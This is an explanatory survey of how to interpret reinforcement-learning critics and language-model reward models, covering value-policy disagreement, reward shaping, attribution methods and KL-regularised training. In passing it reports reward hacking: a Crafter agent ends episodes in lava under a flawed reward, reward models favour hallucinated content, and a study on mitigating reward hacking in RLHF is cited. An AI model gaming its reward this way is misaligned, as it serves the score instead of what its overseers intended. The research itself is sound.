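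The correct move usually led to a sacrifice, and the policy tended to prefer a quieter move. When the researchers steered the network away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This is good evidence that the preference caused many of the errors, and the value estimates would not have shown that it was behind the policy's choice. The comparison somewhat favors the value output, though, because it evaluates the position after the move and so has to look one fewer move ahead.

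Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe until it played optimally and then checked its values in every legal position. In some positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value predicted a loss. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never reached. AlphaZero's training penalizes errors in the policy and in the value separately and doesn't require the two to agree. Its search can also hide a disagreement between them, because the program may still play well.

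A language-model agent's critic can also be better than its policy at picking an action. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a PPO-trained agent propose four actions at each step of a household text game, tried each one in a copy of the game, and had the critic rate the results. The agent succeeded in 70.4% of games when it took the action with the highest-rated result, compared with 56.9% when it took the action it had proposed most often. The policy was the same in both cases, so it had not been using all of the critic's information.

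Part of this advantage came from seeing what an action revealed, such as the contents of a cabinet, which the policy could not have known. When newly revealed objects were hidden from the critic, success fell to 59.1%, but it was still 66.4% when another model predicted the results instead. One round of training on the resulting preferences raised the policy's own success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%. The critic ranked only 57% of action pairs correctly, so it was far from reliable in individual cases. It ranked 71% correctly among the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in value, so a large disagreement deserves more attention than a small one.

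Some value estimates compare actions too poorly for a disagreement with the policy to mean much. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, tested a robot-control model whose value output predicted well which situations would end in success. But its ranking of the actions proposed within a situation was essentially unrelated to their outcomes. The proposed actions were nearly identical, which left little to rank, but the ranking hardly improved when the researchers made the actions differ substantially.

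The same study shows that luck can easily make an alternative action look better than the policy's. Picking the best of 16 actions after trying each one once seemed to raise success from 46.1% to 58.3%. When actions were picked using three trials and then tested on a new one, only 9% of the apparent gain remained. To check whether the critic's top-rated action was better than the policy's, an evaluator should therefore run several trials of each action and confirm the result on new trials.

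Agreement between a critic and a policy can also mislead. In Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, a PPO agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava. This cost nothing, whereas each lost point of health cost 0.1. Since the episode ends without a reward, the one-step advantage of entering the lava is

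A = 0 + γ × 0 − V(s) = −V(s)

By the critic's estimate, ending the episode is better than continuing whenever the state's value is negative, which was true of 71.84% of the states just before the agent entered the lava. In those states, the policy's choice matched the critic's estimate. After a penalty of 2 for dying was added, the agent stopped ending episodes this way, so the original rewards had evidently produced the habit. The critic's values fit that explanation, but the 71.84% would be more informative next to the share of negative values in similar states where the agent stayed out of the lava.

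### Causes of disagreement and how to check for them

Before looking for a cause, it helps to measure how much the critic and the policy disagree. Grupen and colleagues turn the values of the possible next states into probabilities π_v, using the soft actor-critic formula with α set to 1, and compare these with the policy:

D = Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_v(a|s) )

If the delivery robot takes the ramp 75% of the time, and its action values are 4 for the ramp and 3 for the alternative, D is about 0.001. Swapping the two values raises D to 0.50. However, D also depends on the scale of the values. If one move wins and is worth 1, and the other loses and is worth −1, π_v gives the winning move a probability of only 88%, so a player that always makes the winning move and has perfect values still has a D of 0.13. D is therefore more useful for comparing similar situations than for deciding whether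 the critic and the policy disagree in a single situation.

Several causes can produce a mismatch, and each has a check that would reveal it:

| Cause | Check | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The values describe an exploring policy | Run the trained agent without exploration and average its returns | Predicted penalties don't occur |
| The critic learned from old replay data | Train a copy of the critic on new data from the current policy | Values change most where the old data rarely contained the policy's actions |
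| The critic lags behind a changing policy | Freeze the policy and keep training the critic | The disagreement shrinks |
| The actor and critic have different inductive biases | Change one feature of a situation at a time | The policy and the value respond to different features |
| The situation is new | Compare training situations with altered ones | The disagreement appears mainly in the altered ones |

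An engineer can quickly test whether exploration, old data or lag is causing the disagreement by freezing the policy, turning off exploration and training the critic on new data from that policy. This removes all three possible causes at once. To find out which one is responsible, the engineer has to change one thing at a time, for example by freezing the policy but leaving exploration on.

Old data is a particular problem for agents that learn entirely from stored experience. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the critic's target in such methods is r + γQ(s′,π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the current policy would take next. If the policy has moved away from the behavior in the data, the target may depend on the value of an action the data doesn't contain. The critic can then become unreliable, and its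 errors can destabilize the policy.

A critic can also lag behind the policy when all its data is recent. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) describes how a PPO critic learns from states that the policy has just visited, but the updated policy then visits different ones. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that PPO's clipping helps partly by slowing the policy's changes so that the critic can catch up.

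If the critic doesn't catch up with the policy in time, its errors can do lasting damage to the policy. In an experiment in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), a PPO critic overestimated the value of positions along one wall at around the 50th round of training. By the 60th round, the policy had learned to avoid a room that the best route passes through, and it still performed poorly in that room at the end of training. Giving the critic longer to evaluate a fixed policy reduced the overestimation, and the agent learned the best route.

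*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) checks whether its value estimator lags behind the policy during training. A lagging estimator's errors should grow when the policy changes quickly and shrink when the policy settles down. Every 40 steps, the researchers sampled eight new answers to each test prompt and compared their rewards with the predictions of the estimator, which reads the language model's internal states. The estimator remained about equally accurate throughout.

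*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides the best evidence that actors and critics tend to learn different things. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues trained PPO agents with either separate actor and critic networks or a shared one on Procgen, a collection of games that includes CoinRun. Compared with the shared network, the separate critic held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in and 48% less about which action had led from one observation to the next. The separate actor held 20% less information about the level and 23% more about the action.

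Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To accept or reject a part, the agent only needs to know whether the part is defective, but the return also depends on how many parts are still to come. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared most of their network, so these measurements don't directly explain what happened at the wall. But they make it less surprising that the critic responded to the wall while the policy ran through it.

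Different biases may only show up in a new situation, so the last two checks in the table work best together. The altered situation should differ from training in only one respect, which is easy to get wrong. For their 2021 post, jbkjr and Langosco applied Hilton and colleagues' attribution tools to CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins. Hilton commented that the model had been trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the levels differed from its training levels more than jbkjr and Langosco had realized. A change in the model's response to the coin could therefore have been partly due to the change of version.

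## What can be read from a reward model

A critic learns to forecast reward, so an explanation based on its values also depends on where the reward comes from. When developers train a language model on people's preferences, the reward comes from a reward model. Its scores are hard to interpret, partly because different reward functions can fit the same preferences, and partly because a single number doesn't show what produced it. Interpreting the scores also doesn't show whether the trained language model follows the reward model.

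### What comparisons leave open

Suppose a hospital is training a chatbot, and a reviewer compares two answers, A and B, to the same question. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way of learning from such choices. Developers take a copy of the language model and add a linear layer that outputs one number, the score r. The *Bradley-Terry model* then gives the probability that a reviewer prefers A:

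P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / ( exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(r_B − r_A) )

If the network scores answer A at 4 and answer B at 3, it predicts a 73% probability that the reviewer chooses A. Training minimizes −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the answer the reviewer chose. If the reviewer chose A, the loss is 0.31, but it would be 1.31 if the two scores were swapped.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so 104 and 103 fit the reviewer's choice equally well. The reward model could even add a different amount f(x) for every prompt x without changing any predicted comparison. Rafailov and colleagues show that this wouldn't change the best policy either. Training usually penalizes the language model for drifting from its starting version, π_ref, and the best policy under that penalty is

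π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where y is the answer, β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. An answer about parking that scores 9 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about medication that scores 4.

Even the size of a difference is meaningful only if reviewers are inconsistent in the way the formula assumes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this inconsistency reveals how far apart two options are. If reviewers always chose the better answer, their choices would reveal only the ranking.

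### Different rewards with the same best policy

There is more ambiguity when an agent collects rewards over several steps. *Potential-based shaping* assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and changes the reward to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with Φ set to 0 in states that end the episode. Over a whole episode, nearly all the added terms cancel:

G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

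= G − Φ(s₀)

Potential-based reward shaping changes the return only by the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The course notes *Reward Shaping* show that Q(s,a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s), so the advantages stay the same.

To see how different two such rewards can look, suppose the delivery robot starts at a dock, passes through a hallway and ends its trip at a ward. With γ at 0.5, let R give 8 points for reaching the ward and nothing for any other move. Setting Φ to 8 in the hallway and 0 elsewhere gives R′:

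| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Dock to hallway | 0 | 4 |
| Hallway to ward | 8 | 0 |
| Hallway back to dock | 0 | −8 |
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the hallway | 0 | −4 |

Someone who saw only R would conclude that the robot's aim is to reach the ward, while someone who saw only R′ would conclude that its aim is to get into the hallway and that the delivery is irrelevant to that aim. Yet the best policy under both rewards is to go straight to the ward. Under either one, a direct trip from the dock has a return of 4, and turning back in the hallway is 6 points worse than delivering.

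In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policy, and that no other added reward is guaranteed to do so when nothing is known about the environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result as holding for any transition probabilities and any starting states.

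The penalty for turning back is essential. If the hospital added a bonus of 16 to R for entering the hallway without this penalty, a direct delivery would be worth 20, but going back and forth forever would be worth 21.3. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, describes a real agent that rode in circles while learning to ride a simulated bicycle.

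The points attached to a single move are therefore poor evidence of a motive. A claim about what a reward function encourages should rest on something that all equivalent rewards share, such as the 6-point disadvantage of turning back. R and R′ have the same best policy but can still train different agents, because R′ rewards the robot's first step immediately and R doesn't. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that training a learner on shaped rewards produces the same updates as adding Φ(s) to its initial Q-values and training it on the original rewards. The robot's apparent desire for the hallway is thus equivalent to an optimistic initial estimate of the hallway's value.

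The type of comparison determines how much of this ambiguity remains. Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons of complete trips can't distinguish R from R′. Comparisons of single moves could, because delivering is better than entering the hallway under R but worse under R′. Reviewers of chatbots normally compare complete answers, so a reward model that scores each sentence could move points between sentences and still fit the reviewers' choices.

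Demonstrations leave the reward even more uncertain. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that several rewards can explain the same expert behavior. On the icy ramp, where one climb in ten ends in a fall, a penalty of 1 point per climb has the same average as a penalty of 10 points per fall, so watching an expert there can't reveal which penalty applies. If heavier ice makes three climbs in ten end in a fall, the per-climb penalty still averages 1 point per climb, but the per-fall penalty now averages 3. A learned reward that explained the expert perfectly on the original ramp could therefore lead to bad decisions on the heavier ice.

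### Searching for a simpler equivalent reward

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) uses shaping to make rewards easier to read. The method searches for the potential that produces the simplest equivalent reward and plots the result. One measure of simplicity is the average size of the rewards, which favors rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favors smooth rewards. In the hallway example, the average size is 1.6 for R and 3.2 for R′, so someone who started with R′ and searched for small rewards would recover R.

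The method worked well on rewards that had a simple equivalent. In a 10-by-10 grid, Jenner and Gleave added three kinds of shaping, including random potentials, to a reward for reaching one corner, and the search recovered something close to the original each time. It was less successful with rewards that a network had learned from simulated preferences in the same grid, which remained noisy, although the goal tended to be somewhat easier to see. Rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the original. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, the search made learned rewards considerably simpler but left some noise.

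When Jenner and Gleave disguised the true reward of the car task with shaping alone, the search produced simple rewards without noise, so the noise left in the learned rewards probably reflects real errors. Shaping makes only changes that are safe in every environment, so some of these errors may still be harmless in a particular one. Fitting a simpler model to the reward might have removed the errors. But simplicity is only a rule for choosing among equivalent rewards, so recovering R from R′ doesn't show that the robot is "really" after the delivery and not the hallway.

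### Nineteen named scores

Another approach is to build the reward model from named parts. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model, to predict ratings on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. A small second network takes the prompt as input and gives each objective a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum.

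Suppose a visitor asks about a drug dose, and the weights are 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness:

| Objective | Answer A | Answer B | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.18 |
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.16 |
| Weighted total | 0.74 | 0.72 | +0.02 |

The last column works like the reward difference explanations for ordinary agents. A wins because its advantage in safety slightly outweighs its disadvantage in helpfulness. B would have won with equal weights, so the explanation has to include the weights. The split is faithful to how ArmoRM combines its 19 scores, because changing any weighted score changes the total.

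The objectives' names don't fully describe what their scores measure. ArmoRM has two separate helpfulness scores, one learned from human ratings and one from GPT-4's ratings under a different rubric. Most objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, which brings the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. The "helpfulness" term in the sum is therefore predicted helpfulness minus a penalty for length. The correction works on average, so longer answers could still have an advantage on some kinds of prompt.

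Naming the parts didn't make the model less accurate. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, compared with 83.6 for the conventional model that supplied its main network. However, the names don't show how the network computes a safety score of 0.9. The score could depend on the advice in the answer or only on a cautious tone.

### An exact sum that misleads about causes

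The linear layer at the end of a reward model offers a way to look inside. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, starts from the formula

r = w · h + b

where h is the network's final hidden state, w is the layer's list of weights and b is a constant. Each component of the network adds its own output to the hidden state, so h is a sum. If we treat the final normalization as part of w, multiplying each output by w splits the score exactly among the components.

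Nadaf applied this to ArmoRM and to Skywork, a reward model with a single score. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes the result. That makes 64 components per model. Across three categories of answers, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs. This might suggest that the last MLP largely decides which answer wins.

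To test that conclusion, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred answer, replaced one component's activations with those from the rejected answer, and measured how far the score moved. If the exact split identified the important components, the largest contributors would also have the largest effects. The rank correlations between the two were:

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
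| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points, more than any other component, but replacing its activations had almost no effect. Replacing the first MLP's activations moved the score by 30.31.

A toy reward model shows how this can happen. It has four components, which run in order:

- A detector notices whether an answer cites a source. It writes its finding where the final layer ignores it.
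- A scorer adds 3 points if the detector found a source.
- A backup adds 3 points if the detector found a source but the scorer added nothing.
- A constant adds 2 points to every answer.

An answer with a source scores 5 and an answer without one scores 2. Suppose we run the model on the first answer and replace one component's output at a time with its output for the second:

| Component | Contribution to the score of 5 | Drop after replacement |
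|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0 | 3 |
| Scorer | 3 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 2 | 0 |

The contributions add up to exactly 5, but the only component whose replacement matters contributes zero. The sum attributes the points to the component that writes them, even when an earlier component determined whether it would. It also doesn't show that the backup would write the points if the scorer didn't, or that the constant adds the same amount to both answers.

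Nadaf attributes the small effects of late MLPs to other components compensating for them. This can't fully explain the last MLP's small effect, because no later component could compensate for it. The last MLP may instead resemble the constant, adding a similar amount to both answers.

The correlations are rough, since they come from only three pairs per model, one for each category. For ArmoRM, Nadaf averaged the 19 objectives instead of using the weights the model would give them for the prompt, so the score being split was somewhat different from the one ArmoRM outputs. The replacements may also exaggerate the importance of early components. Replacing the first MLP's activations throughout an answer gives the later layers a mixture of two texts. This changed the score by 30.31, nearly five times the average difference of 6.4 between preferred and rejected helpfulness answers. The general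 lesson doesn't depend on these numbers, since the algebra guarantees only that the contributions add up to the score.

Nadaf also added directions that represent concepts, such as agreement or formality, to Skywork's hidden state. For all six concepts, the effect on the score was close to 2.9 times the direction's alignment with w. The formula for r predicts a proportional effect for anything added just before the final layer, so this test may reveal little about how the model scores real answers. For example, adding the agreement direction raised the score, although Skywork gave lower scores to the sycophantic answers in two test pairs.

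### Looking for readable features

Components are also hard to interpret because each can do many things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one recognizable meaning. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained one on reward models that had learned from about 102,000 comparisons about safety. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could be active at a time.

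To find the relevant features, they compared each feature's total activation on chosen answers, h⁺, with its total on rejected answers, h⁻:

s = ( h⁺ − h⁻ ) / ( h⁺ + h⁻ + C )

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how closely the top features related to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the highest rating. In a check on 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

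The top feature, number 1472, had a score of 0.59, so it was more active in the answers that people chose. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The feature may respond to answers that name a harm while refusing to help with it. If the label were literally correct, harmful content would be the reward model's strongest sign of a safe answer. Either way, the label is a better guide to the topic than to what the model rewards.

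Shi and colleagues tested the features by using them to select training data. They ranked the comparisons by how strongly the 32 features favored the chosen answer, reversed the labels of the top 5%, and trained a new reward model. These are the RewardBench results for the 1-billion-parameter model:

| Labels reversed | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 |
| 5% at random | 92.84 | 84.08 |
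| 5% selected by reward difference | 77.70 | 57.54 |
| 5% selected by the features | 71.76 | 91.34 |

The features evidently picked out comparisons that affect safety and little else. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of comparisons also raised the safety score, to 94.20. But these experiments changed the data used to train a new model, so they don't show that the original model used the features to score answers. To test that, an experimenter would have to suppress feature 1472 in the original model and see whether its scores changed.

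### Rewriting answers to test an explanation

We can test an explanation without access to the network's internals. If someone claims that A scored higher than B because A cites a source, we can add a source to B and remove the one from A. If the claim is right, B's score should rise and A's should fall.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose explanations that pass this test. The model first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then suggests several reasons for each preference, and another round of training favors the reasons that passed both halves of the test over those that didn't. That round uses the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

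For one reward model, FsfairX, the results were:

| Source of the explanations | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% |
| Explainer after imitation | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% |
| Explainer after training on the tests | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% |

Explanations in the last row passed both tests more often than those from any other combination of explainer and reward model in the study. Training on test results helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. By chance, 25% would pass both if each rewrite were equally likely to raise or lower the score and the two outcomes were independent.

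The same explainer predicted the reward model's preferred answer with 91.56% accuracy, but an explainer can predict accurately without identifying what caused the preference. If answers that cite sources also tend to be longer, "it cites a source" will often predict the preferred answer even when the reward model's score depends only on length.

Rewriting can run into the same problem, because adding a source also makes an answer longer. He and colleagues try to keep the rest of the answer unchanged, but a rewrite can still alter its length or tone. To check whether the source matters, one could add an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead. If the score rises just as much, the source probably did not cause the increase.

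## How far a reward model explains the language model trained on it

Even if the hospital's engineers knew exactly why their reward model scores one answer higher than another, they couldn't conclude that the trained chatbot will give the higher-scoring answer, or that an answer it does give must have scored well. The chatbot already tended to answer in certain ways before reinforcement learning began, and training usually penalizes it for departing from them.

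### The best policy under a penalty for drifting

For each prompt x, developers typically train the language model to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The first sum is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting version, the reference model π_ref. Recall that the best policy is

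π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives the score in terms of this policy:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

If we substitute this for r in the objective, the reference model cancels:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π*(y|x) )

The first term is the same for every policy. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so J is highest at π*. Lambert gives a longer version of this derivation. The formula for π* is much older than language models, and physicists call it the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered results from control theory.

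Suppose the hospital's chatbot answers a question about visiting hours tersely 90% of the time and in detail 10% of the time. The reward model gives the terse answer 0 and the detailed one 1. With β at 1, the detailed answer gets a weight of 0.1 × e = 0.27 against 0.9 for the terse one, so its probability rises to 0.23. With β at 0.25, its weight is 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46 and its probability is 0.86. The objective confirms that these are the best choices:

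| Policy | Average score | KL divergence | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% detailed (reference model) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 23% detailed | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 86% detailed | 0.86 | 1.58 | −0.73 | 0.46 |
| 100% detailed | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 | 0.42 |

At β = 1, the perfectly trained chatbot still gives the terse, lower-scoring answer 77% of the time. The reward model explains why detailed answers became more than twice as common, but most answers are terse because of the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

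For any two answers, the odds after training equal the odds before training multiplied by exp(score difference / β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that the reward alone determines the odds only if the reference model gave both outputs the same probability. In the chatbot's case, the detailed answer starts at odds of 1 to 9, so it becomes more common than the other only if β is below about 0.46.

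The rearranged formula can also be used to test the reward model. With the trained and reference models, one can compute β log(π/π_ref) for two answers and check whether the difference equals the difference in their scores. For the chatbot at β = 1, the result is 0.84 − (−0.16) = 1, which matches. If it didn't match, the reward model would be an incomplete account of what training did. This test is uninformative for direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, because DPO defines the reward by this log-ratio, so the "reward" only restates how the model changed.

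### Preferred answers that remain less likely

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often trained models give the answer that reviewers preferred a higher probability than the one they rejected. Most models did so for less than 60% of pairs on common datasets. The researchers also worked out what perfect training would achieve from the same reference model. If a share α of reviewers prefers an answer, the ideal training multiplies its odds by (α/(1−α)) to the power 1/β. These were the results on one dataset, with the median ideal figure over a range of β:

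| Model | Actual | Ideal | Actual, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The unadjusted figures fall below 50% largely because preferred answers tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. The adjusted figures correct for this, but they are based on probabilities that no model samples from.

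Chen and colleagues followed three models through DPO training to find out why the rankings were so poor. In the run they describe most fully, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings it initially got wrong by the time it started to overfit.

DPO can nearly stop learning from a pair of answers before it corrects the reference model's ranking of them. Its loss for a pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and the margin m is the preferred answer's value of β log(π/π_ref) minus the other answer's. At the start of training, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and the reference model makes it e⁵⁰ times less likely, which is only a factor of about 0.6 per extra token. With β at 0.1, the preferred answer becomes the more likely one when m passes 5, where the loss is 0.007. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−m), which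 has by then dropped from 0.5 to 0.007.

Even a perfectly trained model can rank answers wrongly. If 90% of reviewers prefer the longer answer, the ideal margin is only 2.2, and the model would keep ranking that answer lower. The ideal figures in the table allow for this, but they may be too high because they treat a unanimous vote among reviewers as near-certainty.

The margins grew steadily during training for most pairs, including many whose ranking stayed wrong. Reviewers' preferences therefore explained the direction in which the model changed much better than they explained which answer it gave a higher probability after training.

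Rankings are also an imperfect guide to what a model writes, since the model might never produce either answer in a pair. Chen and colleagues found that while the model stayed close to the reference model, ranking accuracy rose along with the share of its answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred. When the model moved farther away, ranking accuracy kept improving but the judge's ratings got worse. *AMaPO* (2025) still uses ranking accuracy as its main measure, but describes it as a predictor of performance only within a certain range of KL divergence.

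DPO can widen the margin between the preferred and rejected answers by making both less likely, as Lambert describes. If the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the margin widens, but 14 percentage points of probability move to other text. Comparing the two answers doesn't show what that text is.

### Outcomes that the scores leave open

Training by reinforcement learning also departs from the formula. Suppose a reference model solves a math problem by algebra half the time and by geometry half the time, and both methods earn full marks. The best policy keeps them equally common. If the trained model uses algebra 99.9% of the time, its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.69, so the penalty is mild. The reverse divergence, of the reference model from the trained one, is 2.76. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both in real training runs and found that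 a larger β sharply reduced the penalized divergence, while the reverse divergence fell much more slowly. The trained models had dropped some of the reference model's ways of reasoning, and equal scores can't explain that loss.

One possible cause is that the network can't represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β then favors models that repeat a few safe answers. For example, a varied model might be right 90% of the time with a KL divergence of 1, and a repetitive one 95% of the time with a divergence of 5. The repetitive model scores higher whenever β is below 0.0125, however much variety it has lost.

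Two models can also get equal scores from a reward model and still behave differently because they were trained differently. In theory, training the hospital's chatbot at β = 1 four times in a row, with each trained model serving as the next reference, should give the same result as training once at β = 0.25. Over the four rounds, the share of detailed answers rises from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69% and finally 86%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two approaches and found that they reached equivalent scores from the reward model, but the models trained with repeated reference resets did significantly better on the true reward, the quality that the reward model was supposed to measure.

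### Inferring a high score from an answer

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains bad answers by tracing them to the reward model's training data. It assumes that if the trained model produced an answer, the reward model must have scored it highly, so explaining the score is enough to explain the answer.

Their method uses the output of the reward model's last layer before the score as an answer's features. It represents each comparison in the training data by the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. To explain a bad answer, it looks for nearby comparisons whose weighted average matches that answer's features as closely as possible. If the chatbot gave a curt reply to a worried patient, the explanation might be several comparisons in which the question was simple and reviewers preferred the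 short answer.

A trained model's most common answer isn't always one the reward model scored highly. At β = 1, the chatbot usually gives the terse answer about visiting hours, even though that answer has the lowest score. The rearranged formula implies that, under ideal training, an answer becomes more likely exactly when its score exceeds β log Z(x). This threshold is never lower than the average score of the reference model's answers to that prompt. For the chatbot at β = 1, the average is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.16. So if an answer is more common than it was before training, and training came close to the ideal, the reward model scored it above average for that prompt.

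An engineer can check this by computing the answer's probability under both the reference model and the trained model. If training made the curt reply less likely, the reward model was discouraging it, and the reply comes from earlier training. The original inference is safer when β is small compared with the differences in score, or when the reference model gave the alternatives similar probabilities. It is safest in best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks the answer, although all the sampled answers may have scored poorly.

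Liu and colleagues tested their explanations by reversing the influence of the identified comparisons on the reward model, then training the language model further on prompts it had answered badly. Its new answers to those prompts beat the old ones in 69% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, task and judge. They take this as evidence that the explanations have high fidelity. The procedure clearly improves answers, but the old model had no extra training on those prompts, so some of the improvement could come from the training rather than from finding the right comparisons. Repeating the procedure with randomly chosen comparisons would separate these two effects.

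Inferences from the reward model to the language model need the same caution. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that a leading open reward model often favors answers with redundant spacing or hallucinated content. If a chatbot trained on that reward model makes things up, the bias is a plausible cause, but the chatbot may have made things up just as often before that training.

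### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented real case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern.

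ChatGPT used creature words especially often with users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest. This difference alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playful language could itself lead the model to mention goblins.

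OpenAI then compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks lead to both creature words and high scores. But the answers with those words may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have scored them higher for that. This may not matter for the habit's growth, since training would reinforce the creature words either way.

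The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change on other prompts. But when OpenAI tracked the model over training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with it. The network uses the same weights for every prompt, and if training makes a rare word easier to produce in general, the word's probability grows by a similar factor on all of them. A tenfold increase might take the word from 1% to 10% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.1% of others.

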